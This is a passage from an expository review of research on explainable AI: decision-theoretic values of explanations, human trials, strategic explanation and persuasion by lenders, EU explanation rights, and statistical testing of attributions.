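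This ideal agent knows exactly how likely the disease is for every combination of features, which is what hospitals train models to estimate. Real doctors don't know this. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of limited agent who can gain from an explanation. One perceives only a blurred version of the features. For example, a doctor might overlook a faint shadow on an X-ray until a heatmap highlights it. The other has accurate beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action, and an explanation may help this agent judge when to follow the model.

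A highlighted shadow would not help someone who doesn't know how the features or predictions relate to the disease. They would need direct information about the state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that researchers often don't count such measures of uncertainty as explanations.

The theorem also has a limited scope. It holds for the biopsy because the model is fixed and the unknown state is the patient's disease. When Alice decides whether to sue the bank, the unknown state is whether the bank's model is biased. She knows her features and the bank's decision, but she can't compute the explanation without access to the model. Even a perfectly rational Alice could therefore learn something new from an explanation based on how the model treats other inputs.

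### Three values of an explanation

Guo and colleagues define three quantities:

$$\text{theoretic value} = R_X - R_\varnothing$$

$$\text{human-complementary value} = R_X - R_{A^H}$$

$$\text{behavioural value} = B - B_{\neg \mathcal{E}}$$

$A^H$ stands for the decisions people make without the explanation, and $R_{A^H}$ is what an ideal agent could achieve if it saw only those decisions. $B$ is the average utility real people achieve with the explanation, and $B_{\neg\mathcal{E}}$ is the average utility they achieve without it.

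In the biopsy example, the theoretic value is 0.10 for every explanation. It measures how much anyone could gain by telling patients apart. If it is small, the task is a poor test of explanations. To compare particular explanations, Guo and colleagues split this value into the gain from the explanation alone, $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, and the gain the person must still get from the features, $R_X - R_Z$. For the explanation that singles out type a, these gains are 0.08 and 0.02.

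The explanation that is best on its own may not be the best one for a particular person. Suppose a doctor already does biopsies only on type a patients. These decisions achieve 0.58, which leaves a human-complementary value of 0.02.

| | Explanation singles out type a | Explanation singles out type b |
|---|---|---|
| Value by itself | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Value added to this doctor's decisions | 0 | 0.02 |

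This doctor needs the explanation about type b, although its value by itself is only a quarter as large. The behavioural value separately measures how well the doctor would use it. If the explanation led to biopsies for half of the type b patients, its behavioural value would be 0.01. If it also worried the doctor into doing biopsies on a tenth of the type c patients, the total effect would be −0.02.

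The behavioural value can exceed the theoretic value. A doctor who biopsies everyone gets 0.30, so an explanation that raised this to 0.55 would have a behavioural value of 0.25. But telling the doctor that only 30% of patients have the disease could have achieved most of that gain. Guo and colleagues regard such results as a sign of poor task design.

The human-complementary value is also limited, because it measures information that is missing from people's decisions but not information that they have and misuse. For example, if a doctor always made the wrong decision and did biopsies only on type c, an ideal agent could work out the correct decisions by reversing the doctor's. The human-complementary value would therefore be zero, although the doctor would achieve only 0.20.

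Guo and colleagues also applied the biopsy problem to hospital records and chest X-rays, with heart dysfunction as the disease. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Showing similar patients provided more information than LIME or SHAP did, but every explanation provided far less than the features. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the doctors' decisions contained almost no information about the disease. This is doubtful, because Guo and colleagues inferred the decisions from radiology reports with a rule-based classifier rather than observing doctors choose biopsies.

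### Reanalysing earlier experiments

Guo and colleagues reanalysed two experiments in which people made decisions with help from a model. In one, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. In the other, by Bansal and colleagues, they judged whether book and beer reviews were positive or negative.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (95% interval) |
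|---|---|---|
| Deception | Heatmap of influential words | +0.10 (0.07 to 0.13) |
| Deception | Similar reviews | +0.08 (0.04 to 0.11) |
| Deception | Heatmap of random words | +0.07 (0.03 to 0.10) |
| Sentiment | Four types, two kinds of product | Between −0.02 and +0.01 |

Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between the tasks to what people could do alone. Participants were poor at spotting deception, so the explanations could add a lot. In the sentiment task, hardly any of the explanations contained useful information missing from people's own decisions. Guo and colleagues say that their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the study. That is plausible, but they already knew the results, so predictions for new experiments would be a better test.

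The random heatmap, which highlighted words unrelated to the model's reasoning, achieved about 70% of the real heatmap's gain, and the two intervals overlap. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from something other than the explanation's content. Highlights of any kind might make people read more closely, or trust the model more, which would help if the model is better than they are.

In a third demonstration, an audit of a language model, Guo and colleagues trained one small model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic ones. Judges then had to decide which kind of model had produced a text. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks another network's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. Showing the judges one to five of these features raised their accuracy by 0.00 to 0.04. Features beyond the third added no information,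 and three were nearly enough for an ideal agent to reach the benchmark, so the judges used only a little of the available information.

However, this audit used a language model, Qwen3-14B, as the judge instead of people, so the results show how well that model used the explanations. People can perform very differently from a model standing in for them. In a different task, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that a language model acting as a participant was right 76.4% of the time, while people using similar explanations were right 51.3% of the time (*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*).

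### What do larger collections of experiments show?

Guo and colleagues support their case with a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), that found no significant improvement from explanations. They call it a "meta-analysis of 370 studies" and say about half provided explanations. But 370 is the number of effect sizes, which came from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Explanations accompanied 142 of these effect sizes, or 38%.

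Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.62 standard deviations when the AI's output came with an explanation and by 0.65 when it didn't. This mostly compares different experiments, though, and the ones with explanations may have used harder tasks or weaker models. It is therefore weaker evidence about the effect of adding an explanation than an experiment that assigns explanations at random.

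In a newer analysis, by contrast, people gained more from AI when it explained its output (p = 0.002). Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers on generative AI. The result is exploratory, was not corrected for the number of factors tested, and has the same problem of comparing different experiments. It may also reflect a change in what counts as an explanation, since a language model can present an argument where older tools presented a list of weights.

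### Newer trials

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of an explanation separately from that of the prediction. Twenty-seven people answered visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer each time. Accuracy went from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and to 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence rose only after the explanation, so the explanations made people surer without making them more accurate.

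In a second experiment with 100 people, explanations again added nothing to the AI's answer in these puzzles. But the results were very different for logic questions from the American law school admission test. Cohen and colleagues chose questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them, and assigned 20 people to each kind of help.

| Help | Overall accuracy | Agreed when the AI was right | Answered correctly when the AI was wrong |
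|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

The language model's explanations helped people both accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, so blind trust can't account for the gain. But the groups were small, and even with the explanations, people left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

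Shu and colleagues tried to train a language model to write explanations that improve decisions. People had to decide whether a person or an AI had written a text, and each explanation listed things to look for without giving a verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people and trained a simulator on these decisions to predict how people will respond to a given text and explanation. They then rewarded the language model for explanations that the simulator predicted would lead to correct decisions.

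In a randomised experiment with 1,277 new participants, accuracy was 50.2% with the text alone and 63.8% with the trained explanations. With five other methods of producing explanations, including training on which explanations people preferred and training on a language model's decisions instead of people's, accuracy was between 51.2% and 55.2%. In a smaller study of political speeches, accuracy at identifying the speaker's party was 50.7% with the speech alone and 61.7% with the explanations.

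This is good evidence that training on human decisions works better than training on preferences, but weaker evidence that the explanations did more than hint at the answer. For texts written by AI, 81.4% of the explanations pointed to features that people associate with AI writing, compared with less than 40% for the other methods. No group saw the model's verdict alone, so the experiment can't show whether "probably AI" would have worked as well or better.

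### Does a useful explanation have to be checkable?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help a person working with an AI do better than either would alone only if they make the AI's answer easy to check. Suppose someone has to decide whether a maze has a way out. If the AI only answers "yes", they must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If it also draws a path, they can check the path in seconds and need to solve the maze only when the path is wrong. Such an explanation can help even if the AI is less accurate than the person.

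Most explanations don't let a person verify the model's answer. A highlighted phrase in a film review can be a sensible reason or a bad one whether or not the answer is right. Even when the explanation is a path drawn through a maze, a path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that there is no way out. And if the question is which of three exits is closest, drawing the path to one exit isn't enough, though Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each of the three would be enough.

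Fok and Weld list 29 combinations of study and task. In the five where the explanation let people check the AI's answer, people with AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the others, they didn't. In the remaining three they did, but the AI's answer and confidence score had the same effect without an explanation. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves, when the results were already available. For example, they counted written explanations for law school logic questions as uncheckable, yet Cohen and colleagues later found that a language model's explanations of such questions helped people outperform the AI. Perhaps those explanations were easier to check. Without an independent measure of checkability, it is hard to tell whether this case supports the theory or contradicts it.

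Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without allowing anyone to verify the answer. The biopsy example supports them. Singling out type a can improve decisions by 0.08, even though it doesn't prove that a patient is ill, since 10% of type a patients are healthy. But the two sides partly mean different things by success. Fok and Weld list Lai and Tan's deception experiment as a failure because people with explanations did no better than the AI alone, while Guo and colleagues count it as a success because people did better with explanations than without them.

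The stricter standard makes sense if the AI could make the decision itself. But if a doctor has to make it for legal or ethical reasons, any improvement in the doctor's decisions is worth having.

### Trying explanations on algorithms first

Experiments with people are expensive, so researchers usually test only a few explanation methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, suggest screening methods with an algorithm before testing them on people. They train the algorithm to answer the question participants would be asked, using the same information. If it can't learn to answer the question from a method's explanations, people probably can't either.

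They tested this on two tasks with 20 online workers per group. In one, workers judged whether increasing a certain feature would raise a model's prediction. In the other, they judged whether somebody had corrupted the model's training data by replacing some high earners' ages with the average age. The comparison included GAMs, models that add up a separate curve for each feature.

| Explanation | Effect of a change: algorithm | Effect of a change: people | Corrupted data: algorithm | Corrupted data: people |
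|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% | 100% | 67.4% |
| GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% | 100% | 64.4% |
| None | 60.3% | 48.6% | 67.3% | 40.7% |

LIME was the best explanation for the first task and the worst for the second, which is strong evidence against ranking explanation methods without specifying a task. The algorithm correctly identified which explanations would help people, but its accuracy was far higher than theirs. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using the algorithm to choose which explanations to test on people, not to replace those tests.

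Guo and colleagues reply that an explanation's value by itself doesn't reflect its full potential, because the explanation may help people use other information. This criticism is only partly fair to Chen and colleagues, whose algorithm also received the case being explained. In another of their tests, the algorithm predicted a model's output after being given just 16 examples. It was right 82.3% of the time with the features alone and 94.2% with LIME explanations added. An ideal agent who knew the model would have needed only the features, so this is a simple case of an explanation helping a limited learner.

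### What the three values can miss

All these calculations need a utility function, and people often don't know theirs. Changing the utility of doing no biopsy changes how much each signal is worth to somebody who knows nothing else about the patient:

| Utility of no biopsy | All features | Singling out type a | Singling out type b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
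| 0.7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |

Guo and colleagues propose calculating the value of a signal for every threshold at which somebody might switch actions, and reporting the lowest value. As they define it, this minimum is always zero, because a person whose threshold is 0% or 100% will act the same way whatever they learn. It would be more useful to include only thresholds that a real doctor might have.

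Comparing explanations at each threshold works better. If one explanation is worth at least as much as another at every threshold, it is at least as good for any decision that depends on the same yes-or-no state. Singling out type a is worth at least as much as singling out type b at every threshold. But the comparison assumes that the person has no other information, and the doctor who already recognises type a would be better off with the explanation about type b.

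People may also know things that aren't in the data. If a doctor notices that a patient looks pale, $R_X$ is no longer the best anyone could achieve. Guo and colleagues check for this by adding people's decisions to the recorded features. If the ideal agent then does better, they use the higher figure as the limit. But decisions reveal only part of what people know. A doctor who notices the pallor and decides against a biopsy looks the same in the data as one who makes that decision without noticing it.

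Rich data cause a different problem. Every X-ray is unique, so an agent who had memorised the dataset would seem to diagnose every patient perfectly. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and rejecting any grouping that works noticeably better on the data used to build it than on new data. The benchmark then depends on the groups, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it is a reliable upper limit only if people see the grouped information, as the agent does. Participants in the two earlier experiments read the original reviews, so the limits calculated for those experiments are approximate.

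Some reasons for giving explanations have little to do with making better decisions. A reader of Hullman's post imagines an AI counsellor that advises a student against studying physics because she would probably regret it. If it explains that the department mistreats women, she might enrol out of indignation. Her decision is worse if judged only by likely regret, but she may care about other things too. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases where researchers have specified the decision problem wrongly.

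The reader argues more broadly that explaining a decision to someone is a way of respecting them. The framework can include contesting a decision, because suing is an action with a utility. But it gives an explanation no value if the person would have done the same thing without it. A refused applicant who doesn't intend to sue or reapply may still feel entitled to know why they were refused.

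## What if the explainer's interests differ from those of the person asking?

In the explanation game, Bob wants to help Alice. But refused applicants usually get their explanation from the bank that refused them, and the bank may prefer one that doesn't lead to a complaint or a lawsuit. The bank could truthfully tell the applicant who scored 21 that savings, income or debts mattered most, depending on the method it chose.

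In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) distinguish situations where interests conflict from cooperative ones. When engineers debug their own model, everyone wants the most informative explanation, so having several methods to choose from helps. When a bank explains why it refused an applicant, it can use the same choice of methods to pick the explanation that suits it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that when interests conflict, methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can't achieve what lawmakers want from explanations.

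### How much choice does the explainer have?

Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect an explanation, and demonstrate them on standard datasets:

- The method. They applied four attribution methods to one person's prediction from an income model with 12 features. SHAP attributed a lot to the first feature, while a method based on counterfactuals attributed the most to the ninth.
- The settings, such as the distance measure for counterfactuals or the width of LIME's neighbourhood. Even a single counterfactual method can give many answers. In a German credit dataset, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals.
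- The model. On diabetes data, a linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP explained them differently even for a patient on whom they agreed. For a typical credit applicant, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another.
- The comparison data. In an artificial example with two groups of people, comparing someone with everybody instead of with their own group moved almost all of the attribution from one feature to another.

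People can also deliberately manipulate explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because a bank could defend each of these choices as reasonable.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no "true internal reason" for a decision, so nobody can show that one reasonable explanation is more correct than another. This seems too strong, because the methods answer different questions and each answer can be right or wrong. For example, a counterfactual can be true of one credit model and false of another, which shows a real difference between them. The practical conclusion still holds, because a correct answer gives the applicant little protection if the bank can choose the question after seeing the case.

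Another of their results is harder to explain by a difference in questions. They trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same kind of classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart. Someone who saw only the explanations might not notice that one model had learned nothing about cancer.

We often accept people's explanations without checking them, because people who expect to deal with us again have a reason to be honest. Bordt and colleagues point out that this reason is weaker in a single exchange. A refused applicant may never deal with the bank again, and usually can't check its explanation.

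### How a lender can gain by revealing less

Bayesian persuasion, a part of game theory that Kamenica and Gentzkow started, is about influencing what people do by choosing what to tell them. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't. The sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, updates their credences by Bayes's theorem, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The receiver's credences are therefore right on average, but the sender controls how much they learn.

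Suppose a lender wants its applicants to pay off an old debt. For 30 out of every 100, paying it off would turn a refusal into an approval. For the other 70, the lender's decision would be the same either way. The lender knows which group each applicant is in, but the applicants don't. Approval is worth 2 to each applicant, and paying off the debt costs 1.

If the lender says nothing, an applicant expects to gain $0.3 \times 2 - 1 = -0.4$ by paying, so nobody pays. If it tells everyone whether paying would help, 30 people pay and each gains 1. But it can instead announce that it will advise those 30 and 30 randomly chosen others to pay. Anyone who gets this advice has a 50% chance of benefiting, and expects to gain $0.5 \times 2 - 1 = 0$. That is just enough to make following the advice rational, so 60 people pay. If the lender advised any more people to pay, the expected gain would be negative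 and nobody would follow the advice.

| What the lender does | People who pay, out of 100 | Average gain per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Tells everyone whether paying would help | 30 | 0.3 |
| Advises 60 people to pay | 60 | 0 |

The advice is informative, since it raises the chance of benefiting from 30% to 50%, but its value to the applicants is zero because the lender gets the entire benefit of the information.

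This example is a case of a model by Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*. If an action has a probability $m$ of making the difference and costs $c$ (less than 2), the lender can recommend it to everyone it would help, and to everyone else with probability

$$q = \min\left\{\frac{m(2-c)}{c(1-m)},\; 1\right\}$$

With $m = 0.3$ and $c = 1$, this gives 3/7, which is 30 of the 70. Harris and colleagues prove that the lender can gain almost the maximum possible amount over both silence and full disclosure. For instance, if the action helps only 1% of people and costs 0.021, nobody would take it without advice, 1% would under full disclosure, and about 95% would under the lender's best advice policy.

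Harris and colleagues say that neither side is ever worse off in expectation. For the applicants, this is true only compared with the lender telling them nothing. In the example above, each applicant would be better off by 0.3 on average if the lender told them everything.

Finding the lender's best policy requires solving a linear program that can have exponentially many variables when there are many features and actions, so Harris and colleagues also provide a faster approximation. They tested persuasion in simulations based on 9,282 people with home-equity credit lines. The lender never did worse by persuading than by staying silent or disclosing everything, as the theory guarantees, and on average it did significantly better. Its advantage grew when applicants were less certain about how the model worked, so a lender that can persuade people this way has a reason to keep them uncertain.

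This setup depends on the lender keeping its promise. If the lender in the example weren't bound by a promise, it would want to advise all 100 people to pay, and applicants who expected this would ignore the advice. Harris and colleagues have the lender commit to its policy before it trains the model. But an applicant who sees only their own letter can't check how many others got the same advice, so in practice someone else would have to audit the policy.

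The game also leaves out the action's other benefits. Paying off a debt saves interest, so some of the 30 people whose applications it didn't help might still be glad they did it.

### Choosing among true counterfactuals

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, study a lender with less freedom. It gives each refused applicant a counterfactual and guarantees approval if they meet it. The applicant makes the change if it costs them no more than approval is worth to them, which is set to 1. The lender earns $p - \gamma$ from a loan, where $p$ is the probability of repayment and $\gamma$ is the probability at which the lender breaks even.

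Take an invented applicant with two possible ways to get approved, and a lender that breaks even at 70%.

| Change | Cost to the applicant | Chance of repayment afterwards | Applicant's gain | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.2 | 75% | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.9 | 95% | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The lender will recommend the large change. The applicant doesn't know about the small one and will follow the advice, because a gain of 0.1 is better than nothing.

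Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez acknowledge that this may look selfish, but they argue that a greater improvement is likely to be better for the applicant in the long run. That may be true, but then the benefit should count towards the applicant's own utility, and their algorithm chooses between feasible changes only by the probability of repayment.

The conflict is sharper when the lender also chooses whom to accept. Someone who already has a 75% chance of repaying would be a profitable customer, but if the large change costs them no more than 1, the lender does better by refusing them and recommending the change. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that the best policy works this way, and describe it as more conservative than an ordinary threshold. The person then has to make the change to get a loan they would otherwise have received without it.

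The lender in the model can use only a limited number of different counterfactuals, to protect its trade secrets. Finding the best set is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves every case quickly. A simple algorithm that adds one counterfactual at a time guarantees at least 63% of the best possible utility. If the lender also chooses whom to accept, a randomised version guarantees about 37%.

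On data about personal loans and credit cards, both algorithms earned the lender more than giving no explanations or giving the counterfactuals that took the least effort to reach. In the credit card data, most people who responded to the explanations didn't become more likely to repay when the lender chose only the explanations, but many did when it also chose whom to accept. The algorithm that chose only explanations didn't account for how people over 60 could improve, because there were fewer of them. Requiring explanations for every age group corrected this.

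These results give lenders a selfish reason to explain their decisions, so the two sides' interests don't conflict completely. But Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that people who change their features become as likely to repay as others who already had those features. That assumption fails if people can game the model, as the job applicants did by making their GitHub profiles look busier.

### Fixing the question in advance

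One way to limit the bank's freedom is to decide, before it sees the case, what it must explain. This means fixing the contrastive outcome, the causal assumptions and the estimand (the precisely defined quantity that the explanation must report). Each decision rules out some of the answers the bank could give the applicant who scored 21.

| Requirement added | Answers the bank can still truthfully give |
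|---|---|
| None | Income, savings or debts mattered most |
| Explain why it refused rather than approved | £10,000 more income, £3,333 more savings, £5,000 less debt, or many combinations |
| Report the single change that is smallest in units of typical spread | £5,000 less debt, or £6,250 more income if savings rise with it |
| Assume that other features stay the same | £5,000 less debt |

The same approach works against persuasion. If the lender had to tell each applicant whether paying off the debt would change its decision, it couldn't mix the 30 people who would benefit from paying with 30 others, and the applicants would get back their average gain of 0.3.

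The bank still has some freedom even in the last row of the table. It used a typical spread of £5,000 for debts. If it measured that spread only among accepted applicants and got £3,000, with the other spreads unchanged, it would name income instead of debts. So the requirement also has to specify the data. If a system-level answer is required, someone has to choose the equations that connect the features, and data may not be enough to determine which equations are right.

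The bank also chooses the model, so it could pick one of several equally accurate models for the convenience of that model's explanations, and then answer every question about the model correctly. Bordt and colleagues doubt that even an examiner with the code and the training data could show that such a choice was inappropriate.

Who fixes the question also matters. If the bank chose it, the bank could no longer tailor its explanations to each case, but it could choose a question whose answers rarely reveal anything embarrassing. A regulator might choose better, although no single question suits both Alice and someone who plans to reapply. Applicants could instead choose from a fixed list of questions, which would keep the choice away from the bank.

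An examiner who can run the model can easily check the answer in the last row by entering an applicant with debts of £7,000 and the same income and savings, who scores exactly 31. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an examiner should ignore the bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions for different groups. This seems right for finding discrimination. The tests may resemble explanation methods, but the examiner, not the bank, designs them. But most applicants can't run the model, so they still need an honest answer from the bank or an examiner acting for them.

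### What European law requires

In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that it was unsettled how far the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, required explanations. The leading ruling is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached her score, the firm told her it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that actually indicated very good credit.

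The Court held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, mainly so that they can contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The firm must also explain any difference between the score it sent her and the one behind the refusal. If the firm claims that the information is a trade secret, it has to show that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much she may see.

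The Court added that a national court could accept an explanation of the extent to which different personal data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation answers a model-level counterfactual question, so the corresponding income for the applicant who scored 21 is £40,000, not £36,250.

The ruling usefully limits the explainer's freedom. People must be able to understand which of their data the firm used, so if Alice's bank used her race, it couldn't mention only her finances. But if it used her postcode instead, it would apparently only have to disclose the postcode. The Court also didn't specify which changes to the data an explanation should cover, so a firm with 100 true counterfactuals can still choose among them.

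The EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, if the decision significantly affects the person and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that assessing people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR provisions in the Austrian case concern fully automated decisions, so Article 86 probably matters most when a person makes the decision with help from AI.

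Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending regulation published in July 2026 postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 but left Article 86 unchanged. Article 86's practical effect before then is unclear, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts most systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. If a bank refuses someone credit today partly because of an existing model's output, that person may therefore be unable to rely on Article 86.

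How an AI system affects a decision is a different causal question from the one in the Austrian case. Suppose a loan officer sees the model's score and then decides. To explain the score's role, the bank would have to say whether the officer would have approved the loan with a higher score, or with no score. The bank can't find this out by running the model on different inputs, because the answer depends on how the officer responds to the score. Records of past decisions could help, but officers also read the rest of the file, and a bad credit history might both lower the score and make the officer less willing to approve the loan. The bank could get better evidence by asking officers to decide some cases before they see the score.

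## How can one test whether an explanation is right?

"Income mattered most" is hard to test because it could mean several things. The claim "Income moved this applicant's score by −10 points relative to the average applicant" is testable because it has an estimand, a precisely defined quantity that the explanation is meant to report. Anyone with the bank's formula can calculate that quantity and check the claim. If the correct value is −10 and the software reports −8, the software is wrong by 2 points.

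Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, argues that many foundational problems in explainable AI come from not having an estimand, a defined quantity that the explanation is meant to estimate. With an estimand, researchers can prove that their estimates approach the right answer as data accumulate, and can test them in simulations where they know that answer. Without one, they often ask people whether an explanation looks right. People tend to approve of an explanation of a cat-or-dog classifier if it highlights the animal. But if the classifier relies on the background, the correct explanation will highlight the background, and people will reject it. Ghidini accepts that statistics can't supply a purpose for an explanation, so a correct explanation may still be useless.

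### Explanations as statistics

*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) argues that post-hoc explanations are statistics. An explanation summarises a complicated function in a short list, just as a mean summarises a large dataset in one number. Formally, a statistic of a function is a rule $F(f, P, x)$ that takes a function $f$, a distribution of data $P$ and a case $x$, and returns a fixed number of values. SHAP, LIME and the nearest counterfactual all fit this definition, as do a model's error rate and measures of its fairness.

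Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it is clear which intuitive idea it makes precise. A counterfactual has an interpretation because it answers "what would need to change to get a different prediction?" They think many feature attributions lack one. Different methods give very different answers to "which features are important?", so they can't all capture the same idea. By contrast, the definitions mathematicians proposed of what a machine can compute turned out to be equivalent, which was good evidence that they had captured the idea.

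This shows that "importance" isn't a single idea, but a particular attribution can still have a clear meaning, as the −10 for income does.

Bordt and colleagues want each method to come with a list of the specific questions it can answer. If a measure of the relevant property already exists, as it does for fairness, they recommend using that instead. They also warn that scientists often misread even simple statistics, such as p-values, so most explanations will mainly help experts.

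### How precise is an attribution?

Many tools estimate attributions from a random sample of altered cases, so a second run can give different numbers. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, developed versions of LIME and SHAP that report this uncertainty. They model the output for an altered case $z$ as

$$f(z) = \phi^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0,\; \frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

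where $\phi$ is the list of attributions, $\epsilon$ is the mismatch between the linear explanation and the model, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight that LIME or SHAP gives to the altered case. Bayes's theorem then gives a range of plausible values for each attribution. For one defendant in the COMPAS data, the ranges from 100 altered cases overlapped so much that no feature was clearly the most important. With 2,000 altered cases, sex clearly was.

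To check the ranges, Slack and colleagues calculated 95% intervals from 100 altered cases and compared them with estimates from 10,000. Across two tabular datasets and eleven kinds of image, the intervals contained the more precise estimate 91–97% of the time for LIME and 88–98% for SHAP. For images of a handwritten 4, the number of altered cases needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the precision required, so no single default setting suits every case.

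But the "right answer" in this test was the best-fitting linear explanation, which may describe the model badly. Slack and colleagues prove that with enough queries the uncertainty about the attributions falls to zero, but the mismatch between the linear explanation and the model remains. Their method reports this mismatch separately, so a user who looks only at narrow intervals could easily miss it.

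### A slope that changes sign

Suppose that changing a feature by $x$ units from its present value changes a model's score by $f(x) = x^3 - x$. An analyst fits a straight line to evenly spread points between $-h$ and $h$. The slope of the line is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[x f(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[x^2]} = \frac{h^4/5 - h^2/3}{h^2/3} = \frac{3h^2}{5} - 1$$

| Size of neighbourhood, $h$ | Slope | Share of variation the line explains |
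|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.85 | 99% |
| 1 | −0.40 | 70% |
| 1.29 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | +1.40 | 64% |
| 3 | +4.40 | 78% |

The feature appears to lower the score, do nothing or raise it, depending on $h$. Each slope is correct for its own neighbourhood. With 10,000 random queries, the margin of error would be about 0.006 for $h = 1$ and 0.025 for $h = 2$, so the analyst could not tell from either interval that the other neighbourhood gives a different slope. The quality of the fit doesn't show which $h$ to use either, since the line fits better at $h = 3$ than at $h = 1$.

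Watson recommends checking how each slope and its standard error change with the size of the neighbourhood. If they change a lot, the analyst should treat the linear explanation with caution or abandon it. Here it would be better to report the changes in the score directly. Raising the feature by half a unit lowers the score by 0.375, and raising it by two units increases the score by 6.

### Severe tests

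Watson argues that explanations should have to pass severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. In Mayo's view, passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. A test has two error rates: $\alpha$, the chance that a true claim fails, and $\beta$, the chance that a false one passes.

Suppose the analyst used $h = 1$, got a slope of −0.4 and concluded that raising the feature by any amount up to two units lowers the score. Repeating the analysis with new random points would give about −0.4 again. Repeating the analysis isn't a severe test, because the claim would pass despite being false.

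A better test is to query the model at ten random increases between 0 and 2, and reject the claim if any raises the score. Every increase above 1 raises it, so the false claim passes only if all ten are below 1. The chance of that is $1/2^{10}$, so $\beta$ is about 0.1%. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a true claim can't fail, so $\alpha$ is zero. Few scientific experiments have error rates this low.

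The same test is less likely to detect smaller errors. If only 5% of the increases raised the score, an analyst making ten queries would miss them all 60% of the time, and would need 59 queries to have a 95% chance of finding one. Anyone who reports that an explanation passed a test should therefore say how small an error the test was likely to detect.

An expert's approval usually isn't a severe test of an explanation. In the breast cancer experiment, a classifier trained on random labels had SHAP explanations that were hard to distinguish from an accurate classifier's, so an expert might have approved of both. Watson also points out that developers offer explanations as a reason to trust a model, but have usually tested the model much more thoroughly than the explanations.

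### Does the explanation rule anything out?

A correct explanation may still reveal nothing about how the model treats other cases. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, investigate when this happens. They represent a person's background knowledge as a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be. Once the person knows the prediction for their own case, only the functions in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ remain possible. Once they also know the explanation, only those in $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ do. The explanation is informative if, for a large enough random sample $S$ of other cases,

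$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

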